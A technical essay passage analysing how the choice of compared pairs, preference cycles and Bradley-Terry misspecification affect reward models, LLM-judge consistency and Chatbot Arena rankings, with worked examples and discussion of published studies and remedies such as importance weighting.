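When annotators disagree about the same prompt, a better representation doesn't help. In an example from Dong and colleagues, the features don't distinguish A from C, so the two share a score. If a model with this constraint is fitted to the 9,000 prompts, the shared score equals B's, because A's 3,000 wins over B and C's 1,500 make up half of the comparisons. This cruder model predicts that 50% prefer A to C. The finer model fits every compared pair perfectly but predicts 80%. The true figure is 33%, so the cruder model is closer on the missing pair, even though it misfits all the compared ones.

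Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess loss into a part due to information that the features discard and a part due to preferences that no scores can fit. They argue that richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second, so an intermediate representation may be best. In the cycle, richer features can replace the first part with the second without changing the total. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, both models predict 50% for every pair and have the same excess loss, 0.082 bits per comparison. This loss is due entirely to discarded information in the cruder model and entirely to the cycle in the finer one. With unlimited data and an exact fit, richer features that keep everything in a coarser set can't increase the total, because the finer model can still produce the coarser model's scores. Any harm from richer features must therefore come from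 limited data, imperfect training, or pairs like A and C that the training loss doesn't include.

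## Experiments on simulated and real preference data

In practice, the effect of the choice of pairs depends first on how far real preferences depart from the Bradley-Terry model. Xing found a small departure in votes between whole chatbots. Most other measurements are counts of cycles, which can overstate or understate the departure.

Suppose 75% of annotators prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 90% prefer A to C, so the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. If a different randomly chosen annotator labels each pair, the three labels still form a cycle 11% of the time. This rises to 25% if annotators choose at random, and to 33% with the three equal groups from the earlier preference cycle. With one label per pair, a strong cycle is therefore hard to distinguish from indifference, and a moderate rate of cycles can occur even when the model fits perfectly. Preferences of 75%, 75% and 80% contain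 no majority cycle, yet no Bradley-Terry scores fit them exactly. Researchers need repeated labels on the same pairs to tell these cases apart.

### Cycles among twenty answers

Pásztor and colleagues looked for cycles in majority preferences among answers to the same prompt, using HelpSteer2, a dataset that rates each answer's helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained a small reward model for each attribute and treated the models as voters, counting simpler and shorter answers as better. For each validation prompt, they collected 20 answers, five from each of four language models, and recorded the majority vote on every pair. The majority preferences contained at least one cycle for 57% of prompts.

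This figure makes cycles seem more common than they are, because a prompt counts if even one of the 1,140 groups of three among its twenty answers is cyclic. If the five voters had ranked the answers at random, about 7% of the groups, or 79, would be cyclic. But 43% of prompts had no cycles, and another 33% had between one and nine of any length, so less than 1% of the groups in those prompts were cyclic. Nearly all of the dataset's almost 19 million cycles come from the 2.5% of prompts that had at least 1,000 each.

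Theory also predicts some cycles in a pool this large. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) model the rankings of at least three annotators as random, in the simplest case with all rankings equally likely. They prove that the probability of at least one majority cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. They conclude that reward models can't fully capture human preferences, because scores can match every majority preference only if there is no cycle. But the theorem only covers whether a cycle exists, so it gives little indication of how many pairs a reward model would get wrong. Real annotators also share tastes, and random rankings leave out much of that agreement.

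The votes in the HelpSteer2 count came from reward models, again not from humans. On coherence, helpfulness and correctness, these models agreed with held-out ratings only 59% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each model's own scores are transitive, but its errors can create or remove cycles in the combined vote.

### Cycles in the verdicts of model judges

Developers often use a language model as the judge, and researchers can query it about every pair cheaply. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) did this in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using the instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares language models' answers. They showed the judge each pair twice in each order and averaged the results. They counted the instructions on which the judge's pairwise preferences among three answers violated transitivity.

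They also measured a softer kind of violation. For each of the three pairs, they used the Bradley-Terry model to infer the preference from the other two pairs, then calculated how far the judge's preference was from the inferred one. This deviation is zero when the model fits all three preferences exactly.

| Models that wrote the three answers | GPT-4-Turbo: intransitive | Deviation | GPT-3.5-Turbo: intransitive | Deviation |
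| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear differences in quality | 4.0% | 0.112 | 21.4% | 0.265 |
| Best one far ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 0.134 | 22.5% | 0.259 |
| Top two close, third far behind | 4.0% | 0.122 | 22.9% | 0.263 |
| All three close | 8.5% | 0.143 | 20.9% | 0.263 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo violates transitivity at close to the 25% rate expected from random choices. Xu and colleagues suspect that it can't tell the answers apart and mostly follows biases, such as favouring answers in a particular position. GPT-4-Turbo violates transitivity mainly when the answers are of similar quality, where a small inconsistency is enough to reverse a preference. Its violation rate is the same in the first and third rows but the deviation differs, so the fit can get worse without more violations.

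Averaging win rates over instructions removed the cycles among 20 language models, although a few appeared when the researchers called the judge once per comparison with the answers in random order. The ranking still changed when they switched the baseline against which they measured every model. If the Bradley-Terry model had held for these averages, every baseline would have given the same order.

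Other judges have similar rates. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Rates from different papers aren't always comparable, because papers can define violations differently. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), for example, counts a violation whenever A beats B and B beats C but A doesn't beat C, even if A and C tie.

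More capable models seem to produce fewer cycles. Across 20 language models choosing between items from Quora, *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) finds a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the probability of a cycle. Without the six models with the strongest position bias, the correlation is −0.60, and the rank correlation is −0.43 and no longer statistically significant. Position bias therefore accounts for part of the trend, though perhaps not all of it.

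A single model's choices can also form cycles for the same reason that annotators' choices do. According to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), a model's repeated choices can mix several transitive orderings, and the combined choices can then form a cycle. Collecting more samples from such a model would confirm the cycle instead of averaging it away.

### What human votes show

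Comparable human vote counts, with several votes on every pair of answers to the same prompt, are hard to find, and the best human evidence concerns whole models. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) applies a formal test to votes from Chatbot Arena. The Thurstone model, the normal-curve counterpart of the Bradley-Terry model, fits the top nine chatbots well. The fit worsens as more chatbots are included, and the misfit is significant with 21. The test uses the order in which the answers appeared, so a habit of favouring the first answer could contribute to the misfit. Together with Xing's result, this suggests that one score per chatbot is a better approximation among close competitors than over a wide range.

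Developers tend to treat cycles in human labels as errors. The pipeline for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, looks for groups of similar prompts and answers whose labels conflict. It then corrects or down-weights labels that contradict a reward model aligned with human judgements. In a check of human agreement, this mix of human and automated labelling reached 84% on subjective preferences, compared with 76% for human annotation alone, so much of what the pipeline removes is probably noise. But if a cycle reflects real disagreement between groups of annotators, the pipeline would remove it too, and the resulting reward model couldn't reproduce it. This matters below because several of the experiments use a Skywork model to label the data.

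### Simulations with known preferences

In a simulation, researchers set the preferences themselves, so they know whether the Bradley-Terry model holds. Pukdee and colleagues used 16 items, each a random list of 128 numbers, as both prompts and answers. A fixed neural network gave every answer a true score between −1 and 1. The researchers trained a second network of the same design on simulated comparisons and measured how often it ranked two randomly chosen answers correctly.

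One experiment varied the distribution of losing answers while the true scores stayed fixed and the Bradley-Terry model held. The researchers drew losers with probability proportional to exp(α · score), then chose the distribution of winners so that the correct reward was the same for every α. An answer that scores 0.5 higher than another is about seven times as likely to be the loser at α = 4 and about one-seventh as likely at α = −4. The table gives the connectivity of the compared pairs.

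| α | Losing answers | Connectivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −16 | Almost all very bad | 0.03 |
| −4 | Mostly bad | 0.96 |
| −0.5 | Slightly worse than average | 3.97 |
| 0 | All equally likely | 3.28 |
| 4 | Mostly good | 0.49 |
| 16 | Almost all very good | 0.006 |

Accuracy was poor at both extremes, where connectivity was more than 100 times lower than at its peak. The estimates there are rough, but the differences are far larger than the uncertainty. In a related experiment, the researchers optimised the losing answers for connectivity. This improved accuracy when the true reward gaps were large but made little difference when they were small, because even small errors could then reverse the order. These differences all come from limited data, since with enough comparisons every choice of losers would lead to the same reward.

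The researchers created the misspecified preferences in the earlier experiment by taking preferences that followed the Bradley-Terry model and adding up to 20 three-answer cycles per prompt. Each cycle made every answer in it beat the next one more often and lose to the previous one more often, without changing its total number of wins.

| Comparisons | Average error in preference probabilities, Bradley-Terry model holds | With added cycles |
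| --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 8,192 | 0.043 | 0.081 |
| 32,768 | 0.029 | 0.072 |
| 131,072 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

Both datasets compare the same pairs equally often, and each answer has the same total wins in both, so the best-fitting reward is the same by construction. The experiment therefore can't show whether different sampling would change that reward. The earlier three-answer cycle is the simplest example of this design, and its scores tie only when all three pairs are equally common. A direct test would have sampled the altered preferences in two ways and compared the resulting rewards. Neither simulation does this, since only the first changes the sampling and only the second includes misspecification.

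### Four datasets, one test

Pukdee and colleagues also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. Each model was a linear layer on top of a frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so training changed only the linear layer. They tested all four on the same UltraFeedback pairs, relabeled by a Skywork reward model, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity to the test pairs | Accuracy |
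| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 0.00033 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.00009 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 0.00151 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 0.00090 | 82.2% |

The margin is the gap between the learned rewards of two answers. At SHP's connectivity, the squared difference between two linear reward functions' margins could be about 660 times as large on the test pairs as on the training pairs. At PKU-SafeRLHF's connectivity, it could be nearly 12,000 times as large.

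The researchers argue that SHP yields higher accuracy than the two safety-focused datasets, despite its smaller margins, because of its connectivity. They attribute UltraFeedback's higher accuracy than SHP to its larger margins. Both explanations are plausible, but four datasets are too few to separate the effects of connectivity and margin. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and a slightly smaller margin, yet its accuracy is no lower. UltraFeedback also has an advantage because its training and test pairs come from the same source.

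The datasets differ in their prompts, answers and annotators as well as in which pairs they contain. The eight-point range in accuracy is therefore evidence that the choice of dataset matters, but we can't infer from it how much accuracy would vary if a team changed only the pairs.

### Changing only which pairs enter training

Experiments in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) come much closer to that comparison. The paper studies a common way of building datasets, in which a language model writes N answers to a prompt and a labeller picks the best as the winner. The loser is either a random one of the remaining answers or the worst of them. When a fixed score decides every choice, the higher-scoring answer wins every recorded comparison, whatever N is, so changing N changes only which pairs appear and how often.

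In a simplified version, the loser is drawn independently from the same language model. If no single answer is common, the formula Pukdee and colleagues derive implies a reward gap of about (N − 1) · log(F/F′) between two answers, where F and F′ are the shares of answers that each one beats. For an answer that beats 90% of the others and one that beats 50%, the gap is 0.59 at N = 2, 1.76 at N = 4 and 8.82 at N = 16. With a penalty strength of 1, these gaps multiply the reference policy's odds of the first answer over the second by 1.8, 5.8 and about 6,700. The answers stay in the same order, so a ranking test wouldn't detect the larger gap, but the resulting policies would behave very differently. A developer could partly compensate by adjusting the penalty.

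To test the practical versions, the researchers used UltraFeedback prompts, answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a Skywork model as the labeller. With random losers, 2,048 pairs at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs at N = 2. The advantage of a large N disappeared as the number of pairs grew. In synthetic data it reversed, and N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points with 131,072 pairs. The researchers suggest that connectivity may matter less for the real test pairs, which weren't spread evenly over all answers.

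The saving in labels may not reduce human effort. The researchers write that a simple tournament can find the best of N answers in at most log₂ N comparisons, rounded up, but that is the number of rounds. A knockout tournament among 16 answers takes 15 comparisons, so 2,048 winners would require 30,720 judgements, compared with 8,192 for the smaller N. A large N saves effort only if annotators can pick the best of many answers at a glance, as they perhaps can with images.

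The same researchers also changed how often answers of different quality appeared, keeping N at 4. On a safety dataset, including more low-scoring answers improved accuracy, while including more high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. They had predicted this, because mediocre answers help to separate harmful answers from acceptable ones. On maths problems, accuracy rose when they removed medium-scoring answers. They reconcile this with their theory by noting that most of the generated answers were already good, but they gave this explanation only after seeing the result. All these tests measure how often the reward model orders test pairs correctly, so they don't establish the effect on a trained policy.

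Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested how the choice of pairs affects the trained policy. They generated 200 answers per prompt and scored them with an existing reward model. For each prompt they picked seven answers: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those nearest the mean and nearest one and two standard deviations above and below it. Seven answers make 21 possible pairs, so they built 21 datasets, each using the same kind of pair for every prompt. They trained four starting models on each dataset with DPO and measured the win rates of the resulting 84 policies on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length.

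The clearest comparison keeps the winner fixed at two standard deviations above the mean. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the win rate was 48.2% when the loser was two standard deviations below the mean and 34.6% when it was one above. The usual practice of pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest did about 3 points worse than the best rule. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, so sampling error in one win rate is up to about 1.8 points. The difference between 48.2% and 34.6% is much too large to be sampling error. The 3-point advantage is uncertain for any single model, though the same rule did best in most cases. No rule made a policy worse than its starting model.

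These results show that the choice of pairs can change a policy a lot even when the labels are perfectly consistent. A single reward model supplied all the labels, so there were no cycles or disagreement between annotators, and the differences must come from limited data and the training process. For instance, pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest gave the lowest training loss but not the best policies, and the researchers suspect overfitting. DPO also trains the policy directly on the compared answers, so changing the pairs changes both the answers the policy is trained on and the reward it implies.

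*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) compares several methods for selecting pairs from Anthropic's HH dataset on the same labelling budget. A linear reward model trained on each selection then picks the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two other reward models score the picks, and the results are averaged over 50 runs. This tests the kind of decision a reward model makes in use, but it measures improvement in those scores rather than whether a particular answer overtakes another. HH generally has one pair of answers per prompt, so choosing different pairs also means choosing different prompts.

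Such experiments need repeated runs because reward models trained on the same data differ from one another. *Poolwise* (2026) reports that retraining the same 1.7-billion-parameter reward model on preference pairs changes the order of 15% to 19% of pairs of answers to the same prompt. If a team left out some comparisons, retrained once and found that 15% of pairs had changed order, it would have no evidence that the missing comparisons were responsible.

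No published experiment seems to test the predicted reversal directly with human labels. Such an experiment would need several people to compare every pair among three or more answers to each prompt. Researchers could then train reward models with one type of pair left out, keeping the total number of comparisons equal, and repeat the training many times. Before training any policies, they could check the predictions against the human votes on the missing pairs. With three answers per prompt and ten votes per pair, 1,000 prompts would take 30,000 judgements. That is affordable by the standards of RLHF, since the rankings for InstructGPT took more.

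## How pairs are chosen in training datasets and public rankings

Developers usually pick training pairs by a simple rule, such as using every pair in a ranking or keeping only the best and worst answers. Each rule leaves out particular comparisons, and some rules also change how often the recorded labels favour one answer over another.

### From ranked answers to training pairs

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, which collects comparisons faster than showing one pair at a time. The researchers trained the reward model on every pair in each ranking. Four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36, so the roughly 33,000 training prompts produced between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. The training loss divides each prompt's total by its number of pairs, so a comparison from a nine-answer ranking has one sixth of the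 weight of one from a four-answer ranking. The researchers put all of a prompt's pairs in the same training step because the reward model overfitted when they shuffled the comparisons into one dataset.

This rule keeps every pair of answers in a ranking. A single ranking can't contain a cycle, so a cycle could appear only when the reward model combines different contractors' rankings of similar answers. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, the rate we would see if they split about 84 to 16 on every pair. Ouyang and colleagues asked them to skip prompts where the task was very unclear, and people may disagree more than usual about what makes a good answer to such prompts.

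Other rules keep far fewer pairs. The 2025 and 2026 experiments in the previous section included two of these rules: pairing the best answer with a random other one, and pairing the best with the worst.

| Rule | Pairs kept from 4 answers | Pairs kept from 16 answers | Pairs that can't appear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs in the ranking | 6 of 6 | 120 of 120 | None |
| Best and a random other | 1 of 6 | 1 of 120 | Any pair without the best answer |
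| Best and worst | 1 of 6 | 1 of 120 | Every pair but one |

In both sets of experiments, the labels came from a reward model, so they contained no disagreement between annotators. With human annotators, these rules can produce different winners. In the 55–55–95 example, half the annotators rank the answers A-B-C, 5% rank them A-C-B and 45% rank them B-C-A. Suppose each annotator ranks all three answers and the team then applies one of the rules. C never comes first, so it never wins a comparison under either one-pair rule and its score has no finite estimate, but the gap between the scores of A and B is still finite. The last column assumes a penalty strength of 0.1 and a reference policy that gives each answer equal probability.

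| Pairs kept | Recorded share preferring A to B | Higher reward | Policy's probabilities of A and B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 55% | B, by 0.44 | 1%, 99% |
| Best and a random other | 55% | A, by 0.20 | 88%, 12% |
| Best and worst | 10% | B, by 2.20 | under 0.1%, over 99.9% |

The best-and-worst rule discards the A–B preference of everyone who ranks the answers A-B-C, because B is in the middle of their ranking. Among the annotators whose A–B preference is kept, nine in ten prefer B. The rule therefore changes the recorded preference probability as well as the frequency of each pair, much as the editor in the earlier example did by rewriting drafts. The preference probability can't change this way when one reward model supplies all the labels, because the answer it scores higher always wins.

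### Which chatbots meet

How often each pair occurs is easier to study in public chatbot rankings than in training datasets. The best-known ranking is Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. A user enters a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for one of them or declares a tie. The operators fit a Bradley-Terry score to each model by maximum likelihood and publish the scores on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning.

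The likelihood doesn't model ties, so the operators count each tie as one win and one loss, and each decisive vote as two wins or two losses. They have also suggested dropping ties. Suppose a model wins 40 battles against another, loses 20 and ties 40. Its win rate is 60% with ties counted this way and 67% without them, and its fitted lead rises from 70 to 120 rating points when they are dropped. The lead grows because dropping ties removes the votes in which users saw no difference.

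*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines how often the ranking's operators show each model, using combined data from several sources on 2 million battles and 243 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which submits models to the ranking. They say they began the study after one of their models seemed to appear less often than its competitors.

The Leaderboard Illusion reports on about 5,800 battles scraped from Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025. One model from OpenAI and one from Google each took part in up to 34% of a day's battles. The highest daily figure was 22.0% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka, a smaller company. These peaks are rough estimates, because the scrape averaged about 65 battles a day and the highest of many small daily samples tends to overstate the true rate. That overstatement alone is unlikely to explain the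 tenfold difference between Reka and OpenAI or Google.

LMArena acknowledges in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to improve the experience for users. Under an earlier LMArena policy, a model's chance of selection rose with its score and with the uncertainty of that score. Arena's policy, as updated in April 2026, describes the chance as typically uniform, with some adjustments. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* explains that votes are also reweighted to offset unequal sampling.

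Singh and colleagues also disagree with LMArena about how much of the data goes to open models, mostly because they define "open" differently. LMArena objects to a figure of 8.8% because it leaves out models such as Llama, whose weights are public but whose training data and code aren't. Singh and colleagues count these models separately. They estimate that open-weight models received 29.7% of the data and fully open-source models 8.9%, for a total of 38.6%, compared with LMArena's total of 40.9%.

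The 2026 policy also requires at least one of the two models in every battle to be public, so unreleased models are never compared with each other. Singh and colleagues found 27 private variants from Meta on the site before the release of Llama 4. Under such a rule, the site could rank those variants only by their results against public models. If the Bradley-Terry model held exactly, this would make the rankings somewhat less precise but not biased. Otherwise, one variant could rank above another because it did better against the available public models, even if users would prefer the other variant in a direct comparison.

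Withdrawing models removes many more pairs. The operators stop showing older models, for example when a company releases a successor or ends access. Singh and colleagues counted 205 public models that had almost stopped appearing, compared with 47 on the official list of retired models. Only 38 of the 243 models still appeared regularly. These form 703 of the 29,403 possible pairs, so new votes could fall on only 2.4% of pairs. The share of models withdrawn was 80% for proprietary models, 87.8% for open-weight ones and 89% for open-source ones.

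### How withdrawal can change a ranking

After a model is withdrawn, its votes stay in the ranking data. Singh and colleagues argue that this can distort the ranking when users' prompts change. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

The problem appears in a simulation of four models, A to D, on two kinds of task. Each model's chance of beating another depends on the task. For instance, B beats D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. The simulation has two phases of 1,000 battles each, with mostly the first task in the first phase and mostly the second task in the second. In one run, all four models stay throughout. In another, D leaves after the first phase, and A and D end up ranked lower than in the full run, while B and C rank higher.

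Suppose each phase contained only one kind of task. If D stays, B wins 55% of their battles overall, which gives B a lead of about 35 points based on those battles alone. If D leaves early, the record includes only the battles before it left. B won 90% of those, which corresponds to a lead of 382 points. Because all the models' scores are fitted together, this error can also change the order of models that never left.

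This case is misspecified, because one score per model can't represent strengths that differ by task. But withdrawing D also changes the mix of tasks behind the remaining votes, so D's pairs have different preference probabilities than they would have had if D had stayed. The simulation therefore doesn't isolate the effect of changing the comparison distribution while preferences stay fixed. Its result also depends on the win probabilities the researchers chose. A 70-point swing between two tasks is a strong assumption for most pairs of chatbots, and the simulation doesn't estimate how many places in the real ranking were wrong.

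In a second simulation by Singh and colleagues, outcomes follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Seven models with true scores between 1000 and 1450 are compared in 2,000 battles. The fitted ranking matches the true one when any two models can be paired. When only certain pairs are allowed, it puts the bottom four models in the wrong order, which is the connectivity problem described earlier.

LMArena's reply doesn't discuss either simulation. LMArena promises to mark retired models, and according to its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, a public list of them began in June 2025. Most of the reply concerns a different complaint, that companies can test many private variants and publish only the best one. Singh and colleagues estimate the gain from this at about 100 points with 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points with 20 variants in another. LMArena calculates a gain of about 11 points after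 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and points out that the larger figures come from a simulation in which the researchers chose the spread between variants arbitrarily.

### How few votes decide first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes one would have to remove to change the top of a ranking. Trying every possible set of votes would take too long, so they approximate:

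1. Fit the scores to all the votes.
2. Calculate how much each vote contributes to the leader's lead over a rival.
3. Remove the votes that contribute most.
4. Fit the scores again without them and check whether the order has changed.

For the second step, they use the derivative of the scores with respect to a vote's weight, which is

H⁻¹ x (y − p).

Here y is 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost, and p is the fitted probability that it would win. The vector x has a 1 for the first model, a −1 for the second and zeros elsewhere. H is the sum of p(1 − p)xxᵀ over all votes, with one model's score fixed so that the inverse exists. Upsets matter most, because y − p is then largest. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor of p(1 − p), which doesn't follow from the likelihood. The researchers confirmed every reported change by refitting, so the reversals stand regardless.)

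The method can miss a smaller set of votes that would also work, because votes that have little effect individually may have a large effect together. The counts below are therefore upper limits on the smallest number needed.

| Dataset | Who judged | Votes or games removed | Total | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | Users | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 | 109,892 | 0.015% |
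| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Users | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | Users | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Users | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 | 2,400 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | – | 6 | 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

The smallest share is two votes out of 57,477, whose removal swaps the two versions of GPT-4 at the top of Chatbot Arena. The paper is inconsistent about which version was first, but GPT-4-0125-preview must have moved from second place to first. Both votes were losses by that model, to the much weaker Vicuna-13b and Stripedhyena-nous-7b, and removing a model's losses can only help it. Removing three votes changes which models make the top five, and removing one changes the top ten.

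Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more stable because it uses expert judges and 80 carefully written questions. It also ranks only six models, so larger gaps between them could explain its stability just as well.

### Near-ties or misspecification

Removing two votes can change which model ranks first on Chatbot Arena, which is mainly evidence that the top two models are nearly tied. Suppose a model wins about 75% of its 5,000 battles. If its opponents' scores are held fixed, removing one loss in a battle it had an 80% chance of winning raises its score by about 0.15 points. Removing two such losses can therefore reverse a lead of at most about 0.3 points, while the standard error of the gap between two models with that many battles is about 8 points. A ranking would be just as fragile if every user followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly and the two best models were almost equal.

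Huang and colleagues' other tests support this. After excluding all the battles of the second-placed model, they had to remove 38 votes to change the leader instead of 2. After also excluding those of the next three models, they had to remove 63. Across their datasets, pairs with smaller gaps needed fewer removals. It also matters a lot that the votes were chosen by their outcome. When they removed 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes (about 575) at random, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. In the other eight datasets, the leader never changed.

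Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of the same model to LMArena under different names, so the true gap between them was zero. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly replies that the confidence intervals overlap, which is consistent with the experiment: noise can determine the order of several neighbouring models. Arena now publishes a range of possible ranks for each model alongside its position. The range helps readers spot near-ties, but it comes from confidence intervals, so it doesn't cover errors that would remain with unlimited votes.

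Under misspecification, by contrast, a ranking can depend on which pairs the team chose even when no individual vote has much influence. In the 55–55–95 example with equal numbers of comparisons on each pair, B leads A by 0.44. Someone choosing which votes to drop by their outcome would have to drop about 10% of them to put A first, however large the dataset is, so Huang and colleagues' test would class this ranking as robust at the 1% level they use. But A would have come first if the team had compared C with each of A and B less than a quarter as often as it compared A with B.

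A ranking can therefore pass the vote-dropping test and still be sensitive to the comparison distribution, or fail it even when the Bradley-Terry model holds. A more direct check would leave out votes by pair instead of by outcome. For example, one could score the leading models using only their battles with strong opponents, then only their battles with weak ones. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the two sets of scores should differ only by sampling noise, provided the mix of prompts and voters is similar. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Singh and colleagues ran this check on real votes. Xing's analysis of Chatbot Arena comes closer. It found a small but detectable departure from Bradley-Terry, but it doesn't show whether any models would change places in the ranking.

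### Why a reward model is different

LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 3 million votes and more than 400 public models. That averages roughly 15,000 appearances per model, but only about 38 votes per possible pair. Each answer in the InstructGPT data appeared in three to eight comparisons, all from one ranking. When reinforcement learning begins, the reward model has to score new answers that nobody has compared with anything.

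A missing pair also affects reward models and rankings differently, because a reward model shares features across prompts, while a ranking has only the results against shared opponents. A change in prompts also causes fewer problems for a reward model, because it can score the same style of answer differently on each task. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, each model must have a single score for two tasks.

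The result about two votes doesn't directly apply to reward models either, which Huang and colleagues didn't test. Their formula would work for a linear reward on fixed features, if x held the difference between two answers' features, but an entire network has no such simple solution. Removing two comparisons would probably also have no detectable effect, because so many answer pairs change order when a reward model is retrained on the same data.

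Errors also have different consequences in public rankings and in reward models. If two chatbots are nearly equal, a user loses little by choosing the one that wrongly ranks first. A policy trained with a weak penalty turns a small lead in fitted reward into a strong preference for one answer, on every prompt where the error occurs. This does little harm if the two answers are about equally good, but when the lead comes from the choice of pairs, we can't tell from the fitted scores whether they are.

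## Remedies and what they can repair

Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions reduces noise but does not change the best-fitting reward. A remedy therefore has to either change the distribution of comparisons or replace the single score per answer with something more flexible.

### Reweighting comparisons

The training loss is an average over the comparison distribution, so a developer can change the distribution after the annotators have finished by giving some comparisons more weight than others. Suppose a pair makes up a share w of the dataset and the developer wants it to count as a share v. Multiplying the loss on each of its comparisons by v/w gives the pair an expected contribution of

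w · (v/w) · [H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)] = v · [H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)],

where p and q are again the true and predicted preference probabilities. With unlimited data, the weighted fit reaches the best-fitting reward for the new shares. Statisticians call this importance weighting.

In the three-answer cycle, A scored 1.03 above C when A–C comparisons were one tenth as frequent as those of either other pair. Giving each A–C comparison a weight of 10 restores the three-way tie but makes the estimates noisier. If the dataset holds 1,000 comparisons of A with B, 1,000 of B with C and 100 of A with C, the weighted estimate of A's lead over C has a standard error of about 0.13. With 700 comparisons of each pair, the standard error would be 0.06. At a penalty strength of 0.1, an error of 0.13 changes the policy's odds between A and C by a factor of more than 3.5.

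Chatbot rankings use the same correction. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) fits scores to votes from Arena. Following *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that presented the platform, it weights win counts by the inverse of each pair's sampling probability, so that frequently shown pairs don't dominate. Each vote on a pair that supplies 0.1% of the votes gets ten times the weight of a vote on a pair that supplies 1%.

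However, no finite weight can restore a pair that nobody compared, because the ratio v/w is undefined when w is zero. In the cycle without A–C comparisons, A ranks first whatever positive weights the other two pairs get. In a chatbot ranking, the same limit applies to two private models that the site never shows together, or to a withdrawn model and one released after its withdrawal.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use importance weighting against a different mismatch. Developers usually train the reward model on answers from the starting policy, but reinforcement learning then moves the policy towards answers that were rare in that data. The researchers multiply the loss on each comparison by

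π(y⁺) · π(y⁻) / (π₁(y⁺) · π₁(y⁻)),

where π is the current policy and π₁ the starting one. The preference probability appears in both the old and the new distribution and cancels, so the method needs no new labels. After every 100,000 training samples, they retrain the reward model with the updated weights and continue training the policy.

In a summarisation task, a large existing reward model was used in place of annotators and to judge the results. Averaged over three runs, a policy with one billion parameters beat the dataset's reference summaries 62.9% of the time after standard training, 71.4% after one retraining of the reward model and 73.6% after two.

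It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the weights. To limit noise, the method raises each weight to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into 1.014. A pair would need a ratio of about 10⁴¹ to count 10% more than normal. The method also updates the penalty's reference policy to the latest policy at each stage. In a single-run test of the components, standard training reached 59.6%, updating the reference alone reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two. The rest of the gain could come partly from retraining itself, because two reward models trained on the same data make different mistakes. The test didn't include a reward model retrained with equal weights, which would have separated the effect of retraining from that of the weights.

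Ackermann and colleagues point out that a language model gives every possible answer some probability, so the weights are always defined. This helps little in a finite dataset, because an answer with a one-in-a-billion chance will almost certainly be absent. Their error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. If the largest weight doubles, keeping the same bound requires four times as many comparisons.

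A developer must also decide which distribution of pairs to reweight towards, because different targets can give different rewards, each correct for its own target. In the 55–55–95 example, the reward fitted to equally sampled pairs ranked B first. A policy was then trained on that reward with a penalty strength of 0.1, and the reward fitted to fresh comparisons from that policy ranked A first. Reweighting the original comparisons to match the policy, without flattening the weights, also ranks A first and needs no new labels. Each A–B comparison then counts about 7,000 times as much as a B–C comparison, because the policy produces A about 7,000 times as often as C.

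### Giving near-duplicates less weight

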